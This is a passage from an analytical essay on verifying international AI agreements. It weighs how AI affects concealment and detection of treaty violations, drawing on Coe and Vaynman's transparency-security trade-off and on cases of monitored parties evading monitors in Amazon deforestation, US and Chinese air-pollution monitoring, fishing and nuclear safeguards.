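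This is only partly reassuring. Zhang and colleagues explained their finding partly by saying that older ways of hiding things are often cheaper and more effective, so the software may miss the object anyway. The study is also four years old, and AI systems that can do research could supply some of the knowledge that attackers then lacked. Even so, it shifts the argument from tricks against one program to the harder question of whether combining many sensors defeats a careful hider.

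### What Geist and RAND conclude

American generals have expected for decades that technology would expose hidden forces. Lin's review quotes a US Air Force chief who predicted in 1996 that early in the 21st century it would be possible to find and target anything that moved on the Earth's surface. Geist thinks such forecasts keep failing because of a problem that faster computers will not solve. Each new sensor rules out some false pictures of the battlefield, but it also makes the calculation harder, and the extra work can grow faster than the computing power available.

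Suppose three radar images, taken a few minutes apart, each show the same ten trucks, and an analyst wants to match each truck across the images. There are about 13 trillion ways to match them, and with twenty trucks there are about 6 × 10³⁶. Software does not need to try every combination, but the general problem of combining sensor data is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method guaranteed to solve every large case quickly.

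Lin gives two reasons for hope. The mathematical result concerns the worst case, and the cases commanders meet may be much easier. Commanders may also accept an approximate answer, which can take far less computing. A defender of Geist can reply that the hider chooses the cases and can use decoys to push the finder towards the hard ones. Approximations also rest on assumptions, and Geist and Blumenthal expect deceivers to target those assumptions.

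RAND returned to hiding and finding in a January 2026 report on AI and war (Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues, 2026). According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won*, the report says the fog of war may thicken even with AI combining the sensor data. Geist is one of the report's seven authors, so it does not independently confirm his book. Overall, the report advises the US military to look for uses of AI that exploit "mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience" (quoted in Burdette, 2026, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*). The report describes itself as a preliminary assessment.

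Neither work concludes that a state can hide whatever it likes. Geist claims that total awareness is out of reach, according to another review, Karadeniz's *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2025). The book focuses on the survival of mobile missile launchers and submarines in a surprise attack, and its last chapter argues for "tempered" optimism.

Finding targets for a surprise attack is also much harder than monitoring a treaty. The attacker has to locate nearly every launcher at the same moment. If it has an independent 90% chance of finding each of ten launchers, it has only a 35% chance of finding them all. A treaty monitor only has to discover that something forbidden exists, and may have years to do it. If it has an independent 10% chance each month of spotting a forbidden building, it has a 92% chance of spotting it within two years.

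The chances of detection may not be independent from month to month, since a disguise that works in January will probably still work in June. But more time generally helps the monitor, and it allows for other methods, such as asking to visit. The RAND work therefore applies most to forbidden things that move or come in small pieces, and less to a large building with its own power supply. How far Geist's argument applies to AI agreements depends on how much computing capacity a state could spread out or hide, which is a separate question.

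### Fewer people who know

Secret projects have often failed because somebody talked. If each insider independently has a chance q of revealing the secret during the project, the chance that at least one of n insiders does so is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If each insider independently has a 1% chance of leaking a secret, a project with 500 insiders has about a 99% chance of a leak, and one with 20 has about an 18% chance. An AI project might reduce its number of insiders by roughly that much if it replaced most of its researchers with AI systems. Mulligan raises this as a limit on his own thesis, because human spying is worth less overall when fewer people have access to a secret. Having fewer insiders would also weaken whistleblower programmes and interviews, two of the six verification layers that Baker and colleagues propose.

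The people who remain might be more likely to talk. Mulligan thinks that many potential sources in AI feel conflicted about their work, and that some care more about the danger to humanity than about which country wins. If that raised q to 5%, a project with 20 insiders would have a 64% chance of leaking. But q would have to be about 22% for it to be as likely to leak as the project with 500, which seems high for a small team that the state has picked for its loyalty.

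A better objection is that colleagues don't decide independently whether to talk. They share employers, pay, politics and scandals, so their loyalties tend to rise and fall together. Suppose there is a 90% chance that nobody on the staff would ever talk, and a 10% chance that something has gone badly wrong and each person has a 10% chance of talking. The average is still 1% per person, but the chance that anyone talks is at most 10%, however large the staff.

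| Number of insiders | Chance of a leak if each decides independently | Chance of a leak if loyalties move together |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 99% | 10% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 20 | 18% | 9% |
| 5 | 5% | 4% |

If loyalties move together like this, cutting the staff from 500 to 20 hardly helps the hider, because the large project was already fairly safe. The true figures probably lie between the two columns. Most large projects contain at least a few people with private reasons to talk, such as debts or a grudge, and automation removes many of them. Automation therefore does help the hider, but the drop from 99% to 18% is close to the largest effect it could have.

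Even if AI does the research, the project still has insiders, including the electricians, the chip suppliers and the officials who approve the power lines. They may not know what the building is for, but a foreign agency can combine what they do know with other clues. A spy who cannot recruit a researcher might also steal the records of the AI system that replaced her. Scher and Thiergart think it is feasible to train current AI systems to refuse to help break agreements, and a system trained this way might not do the work at all.

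### Watching the people who remain

Following a trained case officer used to take several teams with vehicles and long waits, so only the most capable security services could do it regularly. Mulligan describes how AI reduces this work. Cameras record who goes where, software recognizes faces and picks out unusual patterns, and a security service can search the records years later and may catch a foreign officer it missed at the time.

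Mulligan also explains why this has limits. Many people in every city drop litter every day, and very occasionally one of them is a spy leaving a message. Suppose 100,000 people litter and one is a spy. A system that wrongly flagged only one innocent person in a thousand would still produce about 100 false alarms for that one spy. The same arithmetic made treaty alarms unreliable when most rivals were complying.

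A security service can avoid the problem by watching a short list of people instead of a whole city. Mulligan notes that it can investigate every piece of litter dropped by a known or suspected foreign officer, which is why he expects spies to depend more on their cover. The staff of a secret project are even easier to watch. The state knows all their names, can make surveillance a condition of the job, and has few people to watch if AI does most of the project's work.

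For this reason, surveillance helps a small project more than a large one. If it halves each insider's chance of talking, from 1% to 0.5%, the chance of a leak falls from 18% to about 10% with 20 insiders, but only from 99% to 92% with 500. To make the large project as safe as the small one was without surveillance, the state would have to cut each insider's chance to about 0.04%. Automation and surveillance together are much more worrying for monitors than either alone.

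Foreign agencies can use the same tools. Mulligan suggests that case officers could use AI to check whether their agents really work where they claim to, and to screen strangers who offer information. He cites a system that told liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy in a laboratory, though he doubts it would do as well in the field. The surveillance system itself is also a tempting target. According to ScienceBlog's summary of the RAND report, an adversary who takes over an AI security monitor may gain access to the whole network. But the same report predicts that AI will favour cyber defence if it can write software with fewer flaws, which would make secrets harder to steal. On balance, AI surveillance looks like a real gain for the hider, because a government can watch a project's staff all year while a foreign agency has only occasional access to them.

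### Violations and lawful secrets

States also hide things that no agreement forbids. Navies hide the positions of their missile submarines, and most people who worry about nuclear war are glad they do, because a country that could lose its missiles in a surprise attack might be tempted to fire them first. AI companies hide their training methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for protecting such methods and advises organizations to weigh the value of each secret against the burden of keeping it.

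Better protection for lawful secrets can make an agreement easier to reach, because a government that can keep its best algorithms secret has less reason to refuse inspectors. Suppose satellites and spies would catch 30% of violations, and AI concealment cuts this to 20%. If the same tools make the government confident enough to accept inspections that independently catch 60%, the two methods together would catch 68%, more than double the original 30%.

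A locked room looks the same from outside whether it holds a lawful secret or a violation. Geist and Blumenthal warn that even sincere efforts at openness may fail to build trust, because each side would have to consider that the other might be showing it an elaborate fake. Negotiators can reduce the problem by deciding in advance what each side may hide. In the 1972 SALT I agreement on nuclear missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to use deliberate concealment that impeded verification by national technical means, but neither had to change the way it already built and repaired its weapons. An AI agreement could similarly forbid hiding the number and use of chips but let each side keep its algorithms private. Hiding chips would then be a violation in itself, even if nobody found out what they were for.

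## The case that better monitoring can itself prevent agreement

People disagree about whether AI will make cheating easier to catch or easier to hide. A third view is that AI could make cheating much easier to catch and still leave rivals less willing to agree. An inspector who confirms that a military base holds no forbidden missiles also sees how many guards it has and where they stand. The government that admits her has to consider everything she might learn, and AI could help her side learn far more from the same visit.

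The standard account of the problem is Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019). It starts from the fact that the world spent $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, about 2.2% of everything it produced. Rivals who arm against each other often end up roughly where they started, so both should prefer an agreement to arm less. The usual explanation for why they seldom make one is that each fears the other will cheat secretly. Coe and Vaynman think this cannot be the whole answer, because a state could always prove its compliance by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time, and something must stop it from doing so.

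### Enough access, but not too much

In the model, one state may arm and the other watches it. In each round, the watching state either offers terms or takes a costly action, such as sanctions, an arms build-up of its own or war. The arming state decides whether to allow inspections and whether to invest secretly in a new weapon. The investment costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, the watching state detects it with probability τ, which is higher if the arming state has allowed inspections. Once the weapon is finished, the arming state reveals it because it wants to use it in bargaining.

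Let W be what the arming state would gain from the weapon, and S the value that the deal creates, all of which the watching state could offer as a reward for compliance. Ignoring the discount for later payoffs, a deal can hold without inspections if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λW − k.

The left side is the expected loss from being caught, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating. This is close to the earlier deterrence condition, but it caps the penalty at S. The watching state can only take away what it has offered, and it would do better to abandon the deal than to offer more than S.

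Suppose each round of secret work has a 10% chance of success and costs 2, and the deal is worth 20. Monitors must notice unfinished work at least 33% of the time if the weapon would bring a gain of 100, and at least 89% of the time if it would bring 200. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. The two states can agree without giving outsiders access if satellites and spies can meet it; otherwise, the arming state has to allow access.

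If inspections revealed nothing except compliance, a deal would always be possible in the model, no matter how tempting the weapon or how slow the response to it. The arming state could keep adding access until cheating was no longer worthwhile, and the access would do it no harm. This result assumes that a single round of secret work achieves little. That assumption could fail in a competitive transition, where a few months' head start might decide the race.

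Real inspections reveal more than whether a state is complying, which creates a security requirement. The watching state must not learn so much that it would rather use the knowledge, by attacking or by arming more cleverly, than keep the deal. It is also hard to trust, because it cannot bind itself to forget what its inspectors saw. A deal with inspections is possible only if the access needed for assurance is no greater than the access that is safe, and sometimes no level of access meets both conditions.

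### Iraq, warships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on three sets of negotiations. The most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein lived in palaces big enough to hide weapons work, and the office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Meanwhile, the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. Most American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that if inspections had not also threatened the regime's security, Iraq would have accepted them in full and the 2003 war would not have happened. Their claim about the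 war goes too far, because a government that wanted Saddam gone might have found another reason to invade.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies could count the hulls. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military work, so limits on air forces would have needed inspectors, which Britain refused to accept. The Admiralty admitted privately that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was tolerable only while other countries did not know. If inspectors had exposed the shortages, France might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

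The Cold War case is the most useful for AI because the trade-off changed while the weapon stayed the same. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and the United States eventually realised that it could not accept the proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar. In a second round of talks starting in 1985, American negotiators asked for access to only one missile factory, using a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. The two sides signed the treaty in 1987.

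The three arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, which shows how important these cases are. The trade-off did not cause all of that spending, since each race had other causes too. The evidence also consists largely of what officials said about security risks, and officials who dislike an agreement have every reason to exaggerate those risks. Soviet leaders came to suspect their own military of doing this, and concluded that it was resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. But the British and Iraqi records were private, so the speakers had no obvious audience to mislead.

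### How AI could close the window

Suppose access is measured on a scale from 0, where inspectors see nothing, to 100, where they can go anywhere at any time. If monitors without AI need at least 60 to be confident of catching a cheat, and the watched state can safely grant up to 70, then any level from 60 to 70 would work for both sides.

Now AI analysis gives the monitors the same confidence with access of only 40. But it also lets them infer much more from whatever they see, so the watched state is no longer safe above 35. No level of access now gives the monitors enough confidence while keeping the state safe. A deal that was possible before has become impossible, even though detection has improved at every level of access.

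| What AI does | Access needed | Access that is safe | Possible deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 70 | 60 to 70 |
| Helps monitors detect violations | 40 | 70 | 40 to 70 |
| Also helps monitors infer other secrets | 40 | 35 | None |
| The same, but the host can shield some secrets | 40 | 50 | 40 to 50 |
| Only helps the host hide violations | 75 | 70 | None |

The window was 10 points wide and the access needed fell by 20, so the safe level could have fallen by 30 without closing the window. Nobody has measured either limit for AI, and these numbers illustrate only that the outcome depends on which limit moves further. A single scale also leaves out the kind of access, and the missile negotiators of the 1980s succeeded partly by changing it. The narrower inspections and the sensor both exposed far fewer secrets, and Washington judged the assurance sufficient even though the Soviet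 Union could still have hidden some violations.

### What makes a monitoring tool acceptable

In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, Vaynman (2021) worked out how new technologies would change these limits. She looked at whether a tool improves unilateral monitoring, offers demonstrable control, and helps a state conceal things. She separated hiding violations from hiding lawful secrets, because the first makes agreements harder and the second makes them easier.

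Her new idea was demonstrable control, which means being able to show the watched party exactly what a monitoring tool collects and what it does not. A host can restrict where human inspectors go and how long they stay, and can confiscate their notes, but it can't control where they look or what they remember. A fixed camera is better because both sides can agree on its resolution and the direction it points. The watched party must also be able to see that these limits are real, which can create a second trade-off, since explaining how a tool works may reveal the monitor's own secrets.

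Vaynman's ratings for small satellites and AI differ sharply:

| | Small satellites | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral monitoring | Much better, with cheap and frequent images | Better through speed, worse through unexpected failures |
| Demonstrable control | Mostly irrelevant, since nobody enters the country | Very low |
| Hiding violations | Harder, though knowing what satellites see helps in designing decoys | Easier, through forged data |
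| Hiding lawful secrets | Harder, so inspections have less left to expose | Perhaps slightly easier |
| Overall effect on agreements | More likely | Less likely |

Satellites have another advantage in Vaynman's account. A government accusing a rival can show others a commercial satellite image, whereas it has to ask them to trust secret intelligence. AI scores badly mainly because it offers little demonstrable control. The host cannot see what an AI tool might extract from a camera feed, and the monitor will not want to reveal its algorithms. Vaynman adds that AI could cause trouble even if inspectors never use it on site. A host used to have a fair idea of what it needed to hide, but if its rival can run all the data it collects through AI analysis at home, the host no longer knows which data matter.

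A commercial dispute illustrates low demonstrable control. Fortune (2025) reports that China's internet regulator summoned the American chip maker Nvidia in July 2025 because it feared that someone could track the company's H20 chips and switch them off remotely. According to The Jakarta Post (2025), the regulator was also worried about an American proposal to build tracking into exported chips. Beijing may also have had commercial motives. But knowing where the chips are is among the first things an AI agreement would need, and the regulator objected that a tracking device might do more than its maker admitted.

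Some designers of nuclear inspections respond to this problem by collecting less data. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes a test that records only simple counts, because a full spectrum contains so much data that nobody could prove it free of secrets. AI gives inspectors a reason to collect more, since it makes rich data more useful.

### Which of Vaynman's assumptions have aged

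Much of Vaynman's evidence that AI is brittle came from image classifiers that small changes to a picture could fool, for example into labeling a sloth as a racing car. Image recognition has since improved, and the later RAND study found many such attacks infeasible in the field. Vaynman also expected forgers to use generative adversarial networks, in which one program makes fakes and another tries to spot them. That detail is out of date, but forgery is now a greater concern because a typed description can produce a fake satellite image.

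Vaynman's assumption that states keep their AI algorithms secret is now only partly true. Many capable models are public, and *Verification for International AI Governance* notes that people can modify and run open models on ordinary consumer hardware. Two governments could therefore build an inspection tool from a model that both had examined. Vaynman recommended developing such tools jointly, and pointed out that American and Soviet scientists had cooperated on monitoring technology even when relations were tense.

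She was right that neural networks are hard to explain, and they still are. This matters less when an AI inspector runs on a sealed machine, because the host can watch the machine's memory being erased afterwards. AI therefore need not score badly on demonstrable control, though engineers have yet to show that this arrangement works against a capable state.

In 2021 Vaynman could treat AI largely as a faster way to sort images and signals. Current systems can read documents, code and sensor data together, which makes it even harder for a host to know what a small disclosure reveals. Her rating now seems to underestimate how useful AI is for inspection, and perhaps also how much a rival can infer afterwards.

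### Where AI sits among other technologies

The severity of the trade-off also depends on what the agreement limits. In 2023 Vaynman and fellow political scientist Tristan Volpe compared 24 weapons technologies on two scales. The first is how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses, which determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. The second is how deeply the technology is built into the armed forces and the civilian economy, which determines how much else an inspector might learn.

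| | Few uses | Built into many activities |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles after 1970: best prospects | Warships: deals that avoid or restrict inspections |
| **Military use hard to distinguish** | Nuclear materials: deals with intrusive inspections | Anti-satellite and cyber weapons: almost no deals |

Nuclear technology shows why the second scale matters. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so only inspectors can tell which it is doing. States accept inspections because nuclear plants are isolated from most other military activity, so inspectors learn little about it. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, but satellites were part of ordinary military operations by the 1970s, so inspections would have revealed more about those operations. The superpowers tried and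 failed three times to ban anti-satellite weapons. The clearest exception in this group is the Biological Weapons Convention, which states signed without a system for checking compliance. American drug companies later lobbied against adding one because they feared losing trade secrets, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the worst group because military and civilian AI systems may differ only in their code, and both armies and companies will use AI for almost everything. The American defence think tank NIPP (2026) similarly calls it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that a treaty can count and cap. It says the real contest is over inputs such as compute, chip factories and talent.

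But a treaty can count some of those inputs. Daley places the compute used for the most advanced AI somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology. A large training cluster is fairly visible, but it may also serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces, so an inspector who checks how it works could learn about all of them.

The wording of the limit can change where AI falls on the first scale. If an agreement bans only military AI, monitors have to tell military training from civilian training. If it caps all training above a certain size, they only have to measure the size. But the cap also restricts useful civilian work, and this drawback grows as AI becomes more useful. Coe and Vaynman point out that the powers of the 1920s and 1930s could have made limits on mechanised armies easy to check by banning motor vehicles, but might have found the loss to their economies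 too great. The wording makes less difference on the second scale, because the cluster still holds everybody's secrets.

### Why one improvement can undo another

Daley argues that these problems make one another worse. In his example, an agreement requires the United States and China to declare any training run above a set amount of compute and let monitors check it. Even routine records could be revealing. Summary reports collected over time might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a pattern of chip failures might show how reliable a country's computing base is. Combined with data on power use and hiring, such records could suggest how fast the country could expand AI development in an emergency. The host must also allow for the possibility that better AI systems will analyse the stored data years later.

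The difficulty then builds in a loop:

1. The host fears what its rival could infer, so it restricts the data it hands over.
2. With less data, the monitors are less sure that the host is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement in the monitoring country use this doubt to demand a higher standard of proof, as opponents of a nuclear test ban once did.
4. Meeting the higher standard takes more access, and the host becomes more afraid.

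Better AI analysis eases the doubt in the second step but adds to the fear in the first. Stricter protection for secrets does the reverse. Algorithmic progress gives the opponents in the third step new arguments, because a compute limit that once prevented dangerous systems may no longer do so.

Daley explains the direction of the loop but not its strength, which affects whether the parties can agree. Suppose the monitors ask for 10 more points of access, and the host reacts to each request by withholding half as much in other data. If the monitors respond to each loss by asking for 80% of it back in some other form, their next request is for 4 points, then 1.6, and all their requests total about 17. The parties can accept that total if the window is wide enough. But if each request provokes a larger one, the talks collapse. The missile negotiations of the 1980s ended in a settlement, so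 the loop does not always prevent agreement.

To slow it, Daley proposes what he calls filterability. A monitoring channel should pass on evidence of compliance separately from everything else, and the host should be able to check what data the channel collected and who kept it. He accepts that some information will always leak, and whether engineers can build such channels for AI is still uncertain. He also wants experts from both sides to test doubtful claims about evasion before governments commit to positions, so that opponents cannot raise a new technical objection each time a deal comes close.

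### Watching without permission

Everything so far concerns access that the host must grant. A satellite photographs the same military base whether or not a treaty exists, so using its pictures to check compliance reveals nothing new. The naval treaties between the wars and SALT I also relied on monitoring that needed no access from the host. Such unilateral monitoring can also make inspections easier to accept. If satellites have already revealed where a base is, its location is no longer a reason to keep inspectors out. In the worked example, satellites that cut the access needed from 40 to 30 would reopen the window between 30 and 35. This supports the Institute for Progress's recommendation that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute without the host's consent.

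The exception does not hold completely. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that later nuclear treaties up to New START, like SALT I, forbade each side to interfere with the other's monitoring. A state that promises not to hide its missiles from satellites exposes slightly more than one that promises nothing. AI is a larger complication, because software that finds more in satellite pictures will also find more in inspectors' reports. The same progress could therefore make it easier to reach agreements without inspectors but harder to reach agreements with them.

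It is also unclear how much satellites alone achieved. Coe and Vaynman credit them with the success of SALT I, after talks on a similar freeze had failed in 1964. Vaynman and Volpe give more of the credit to a change in the rockets. In the early 1960s, military missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the missiles sat in silos and the space rockets did not, so American analysts could tell them apart without inspectors. On this account, better satellite images help only when what is banned looks different from what is allowed.

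This is a problem for many AI agreements. A data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one running models for customers, so finding it is far from enough to show how it is used, as Baker and colleagues stress. Smaller facilities may go unnoticed because their outward signs are weaker, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that unilateral monitoring alone cannot reliably verify compliance with rules on how developers build and use AI.

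The exception therefore covers only some possible agreements. The United States and China could check a limit on the number of very large data centres mostly from outside, at little extra risk to either. Checking a rule about what those data centres may train would require access to what happens inside them. *Verification for International AI Governance* still expects workable compromises for most of the agreements it examines, but says that serious preparation would have to start at least a year, and perhaps several, before such rules could be fully verified.

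## What happened when monitoring improved in other fields

Nobody has yet policed an AI agreement, so the best evidence on how people react to closer monitoring comes from forests, factories, fishing grounds and nuclear plants. When recorded violations fall after monitoring improves, the watched party may have started to comply, or it may have learned where the monitors can't look. The monitors' own records look much the same in both cases, so the most useful studies check them against a second source, usually satellite observations that the watched party had no reason to evade.

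### Clearing the Amazon in smaller pieces

In 2004 Brazil began using a satellite system called DETER to catch illegal clearing in the Amazon. It compares pictures of the same place on different dates and sends the environmental police the location of any new gap in the forest. Annual clearing fell from over 27,000 square kilometres in 2004 to about 4,500 in 2012. But Brazil also protected more land and restricted farm credit in those years, and crop prices changed, so the fall by itself is weak evidence that the satellites reduced clearing.

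Police go where forest is being cleared, so comparing heavily and lightly policed districts does not show whether policing reduces clearing. Assunção, Gandour and Rocha (2023), in *DETER-ing Deforestation in the Amazon*, used cloud cover to get around this problem. DETER's satellites cannot see through cloud, so a cloudy district gets fewer alerts and fewer police visits, regardless of how much forest its landowners clear. The three economists followed 521 municipalities from 2006 to 2016, used fines to measure police presence, and adjusted for rain, temperature and crop prices. Where clouds had kept the police away, landowners cleared more forest the following year. On average, increasing enforcement by half cut clearing by about 25%, whereas a simple comparison of fines with clearing would have shown no effect.

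Two checks support the result. Cloud cover in later years was unrelated to clearing in the current year, and before DETER existed, cloudy years did not lead to more clearing. An earlier version of the paper also ruled out that clearing had simply moved next door. The statistical evidence is adequate but not overwhelming, and under one alternative way of grouping the data the effect is significant only at the 8% level. Assunção and his co-authors also simulated the decade without DETER and estimated that 279,000 square kilometres would have been cleared from 2007 to 2016, compared with the actual 69,500. That estimate needs more caution, because a typical swing in cloud cover changed enforcement by only about a quarter and the simulation extrapolates from this to a much larger drop.

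Reaching the site quickly seems to have mattered as much as detecting the clearing. Landowners often never pay their fines, and Brazilian officers can seize or destroy a tractor only if they arrive while somebody is still using it. DETER got the officers there sooner. The study cannot show whether landowners cleared less because they feared a visit or because they had lost their machines.

Landowners adapted to DETER, which could detect only clearings larger than 25 hectares. Assunção, Gandour and colleagues (2015) report in *Deforestation Scale and Farm Size* that smaller patches grew from under a quarter of the cleared area in 2002 to more than half by the early 2010s. To find out who was responsible, they matched the clearings to about 71,000 registered properties in two states.

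In Mato Grosso, a state of big soybean farms, large properties did about 70% of the clearing throughout, so the same landowners had apparently switched to smaller patches. In Pará, by contrast, the share cleared by small properties rose from 15% to about 40%, partly because smallholders had mostly cleared small patches all along and DETER had never given the police much reason to visit them.

Still, from 2002 to 2012 clearing fell by more than 90% on properties of every size in Mato Grosso and on medium and large ones in Pará, and by 69% on small ones in Pará. People who had learned to stay under the threshold were also clearing much less. The main weakness of this evidence is that registration was voluntary for most of the period, and anyone planning to clear forest had a good reason not to register.

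The official statistics raise a deeper problem. They come from PRODES, a yearly survey that uses sharper images than DETER but ignores patches under 6.25 hectares, dry forest and regrown forest. In 2008 Brazil started using PRODES to decide whom to punish. *Are Brazil's Deforesters Avoiding Detection?* (Richards, Arima and colleagues, 2016) compared PRODES with an independent satellite dataset.

| Average forest loss per year | 2002–2008 | 2009–2013 | Fall |
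|---|---|---|---|
| Official survey (PRODES) | about 19,000 km² | about 5,000 km² | 74% |
| Independent dataset | about 20,000 km² | about 10,000 km² | 50% |

Much of the later gap comes from types of forest that PRODES never covered, so evasion explains only part of it. Richards and colleagues estimate that landowners avoiding the survey hid as much as 9,000 square kilometres of clearing after 2008. That averages 1,800 a year over five years, while the official annual figure fell by about 7,000 from its 2008 level. On these numbers, evasion accounts for roughly a quarter of the apparent improvement after 2008, and the rest was real.

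The cloud study's estimate should be discounted in a similar way, because the study measured clearing with PRODES. If policing pushed some landowners to clear land in places that PRODES doesn't monitor, the true effect of enforcement was smaller than 25%.

Brazil was slow to respond. According to the Climate Policy Initiative, the original DETER kept its 25-hectare minimum until 2017, 13 years after its launch, although a new version began operating in 2015. Meanwhile, clearings became smaller still. An analysis cited by NASA found that the number of clearings above 50 hectares fell by 46% between 2001–2007 and 2008–2014, while the number below one hectare rose by 34%. These figures count clearings rather than area, and one clearing above 50 hectares covers more land than fifty below one hectare.

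### Cleaner air on the days that count

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) saves money by running many of its air monitors only one day in six, and it publishes the schedule a year ahead. A county with dirty air can lose highway funding, and its factories face stricter rules, so local governments have a reason to want low pollution readings on the scheduled days.

*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021) used satellite readings to compare pollution on the one day in six when some air monitors ran with pollution on the other five. Across 1,193 monitoring sites from 2001 to 2013, particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days than on unmonitored ones. The gap was over 7% when the county's pollution in the previous month had exceeded the annual legal standard, and close to zero when its air had recently been good. There was no gap around monitors that ran every day, or around monitors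 for pollutants with no legal limit. When the EPA retired a one-in-six-day monitor, the gap there closed because pollution rose on the days that had been monitored.

The polluters seem to have cut back briefly on days when the monitors were running and then returned to normal. Zou found one way local governments may have helped them. Cities were about 10% more likely to issue a public air-quality warning on those days. These warnings ask people to drive less and save energy. The increase accounts for only around 100 of the 6,232 warnings he studied, so there must be other ways too.

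Because the monitors ran one day in six on a published schedule, polluters could cut emissions only on the days when the air was measured. Randomly chosen days would have prevented this, but the EPA chose a fixed calendar because random days would have been harder to administer. Daily monitoring would have cost about $41,000 a year per site instead of $21,000, or an extra $12 million a year across roughly 600 sites.

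Monitoring one day in three may be nearly enough. At sites on that schedule, Zou found a pollution gap of less than 0.3% between monitored and unmonitored days, too small to distinguish from zero, though he saw signs of gaming at the sites far from any daily monitor. The EPA Office of Inspector General (2025) later found larger gaps. According to Oil & Gas Watch, it found that soot was about 9% higher at one-in-three-day sites when the monitors were off, and about 4% higher at daily sites when their monitors went down. Oil & Gas Watch also reports that nearly 36% of intermittent sites had dirtier air when their monitors were off. The 36% figure means little unless it counts only clear differences, since chance alone would make about half of all sites look dirtier on their days off. The inspector general did not accuse any particular site of cheating.

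A local government could also switch off a monitor when it expects bad air. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) designed a test of whether monitors tend to shut down when bad air is expected.

In China, the weak point in pollution monitoring was the local officials who reported the readings. Their promotions depended partly on meeting targets, but nobody checked the figures they sent to Beijing, so they could leave out the worst hours or write down a lower number. From 2012 onwards, the central government connected the monitors to a system that sent it the readings in real time and raised an alarm when readings from neighbouring stations didn't match.

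Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, collected the dates when 654 stations in 123 cities switched to automatic readings. Reported levels of PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) jumped immediately and stayed high. The increase was 35% of the later average, or about 54% of the lower level that officials had been reporting. Satellite measurements did not jump, and the stations kept the same PM10 instruments, so the air had not become dirtier and officials had been hiding about a third of the pollution.

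The American Economic Association's city-by-city summary gives a somewhat smaller average increase, about 30%, with a clear jump in 33 cities. Some cities could choose their dates and might have picked a time of year when pollution was falling anyway, which would make the jump look smaller than it was.

This is the clearest success among the cases, and an unusual one. Automation took away the officials' easiest method, altering the numbers on their way to Beijing. People could still tamper with the air near a monitor, and Chinese media have reported people spraying water in front of monitors. The US embassy in Beijing provided a useful independent check when it began publishing its own hourly readings in 2008. These were typically higher than the official ones, which helped create the public pressure for reform. Turiel and Kaufmann (2021), in *Air pollution data in five Chinese cities differs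 for local VS US*, also found significant differences between readings from local stations and those from American embassies and consulates.

### Fishing boats missing from the map

Large ships usually broadcast their position by radio to avoid collisions, and anyone can collect the signals. A captain who wants privacy can switch the transmitter off. In *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Nature, 2024), Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues trained software to find ships in radar and other satellite images from 2017 to 2021, then compared those ships with the public signals. They found that 72% to 76% of industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking, compared with 21% to 30% of transport and energy vessels.

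This is an impressive gain for monitors, because a captain cannot switch off a ship's radar reflection. But a ship missing from public tracking may not be breaking any law, since many countries do not require fishing boats to broadcast publicly. The study supports the claim that AI helps monitors see more, because it shows what the old method missed. It does not show whether captains changed their behaviour to comply with the rules once satellites could find them.

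### Covert nuclear programmes

Nuclear inspections are a closer parallel to monitoring an AI treaty, because the evaders are states. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the declarations. For decades its inspectors looked mainly at declared sites, so the obvious way for a government to pursue a bomb in secret was to build at undeclared ones.

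Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon while inspectors were regularly visiting its declared facilities, and the extent of its programme became known only after it lost the Gulf War in 1991. In 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed undeclared nuclear sites in Iran. Syria was secretly building a reactor until foreign intelligence discovered it and Israel bombed it in 2007. Routine inspection of declared sites exposed none of these three programmes.

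*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviewed the whole record and reached a more favourable conclusion. The early IAEA system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, but each of the weapons programmes involved was discovered or abandoned before it produced a bomb. After Iraq, the agency gained wider powers to investigate undeclared sites in countries that consented. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest system of each type: these expanded IAEA inspections, the later US–Soviet and US–Russian missile treaties, and the worldwide network of sensors that detects nuclear tests. Each detected the few serious violations known to have been attempted under it.

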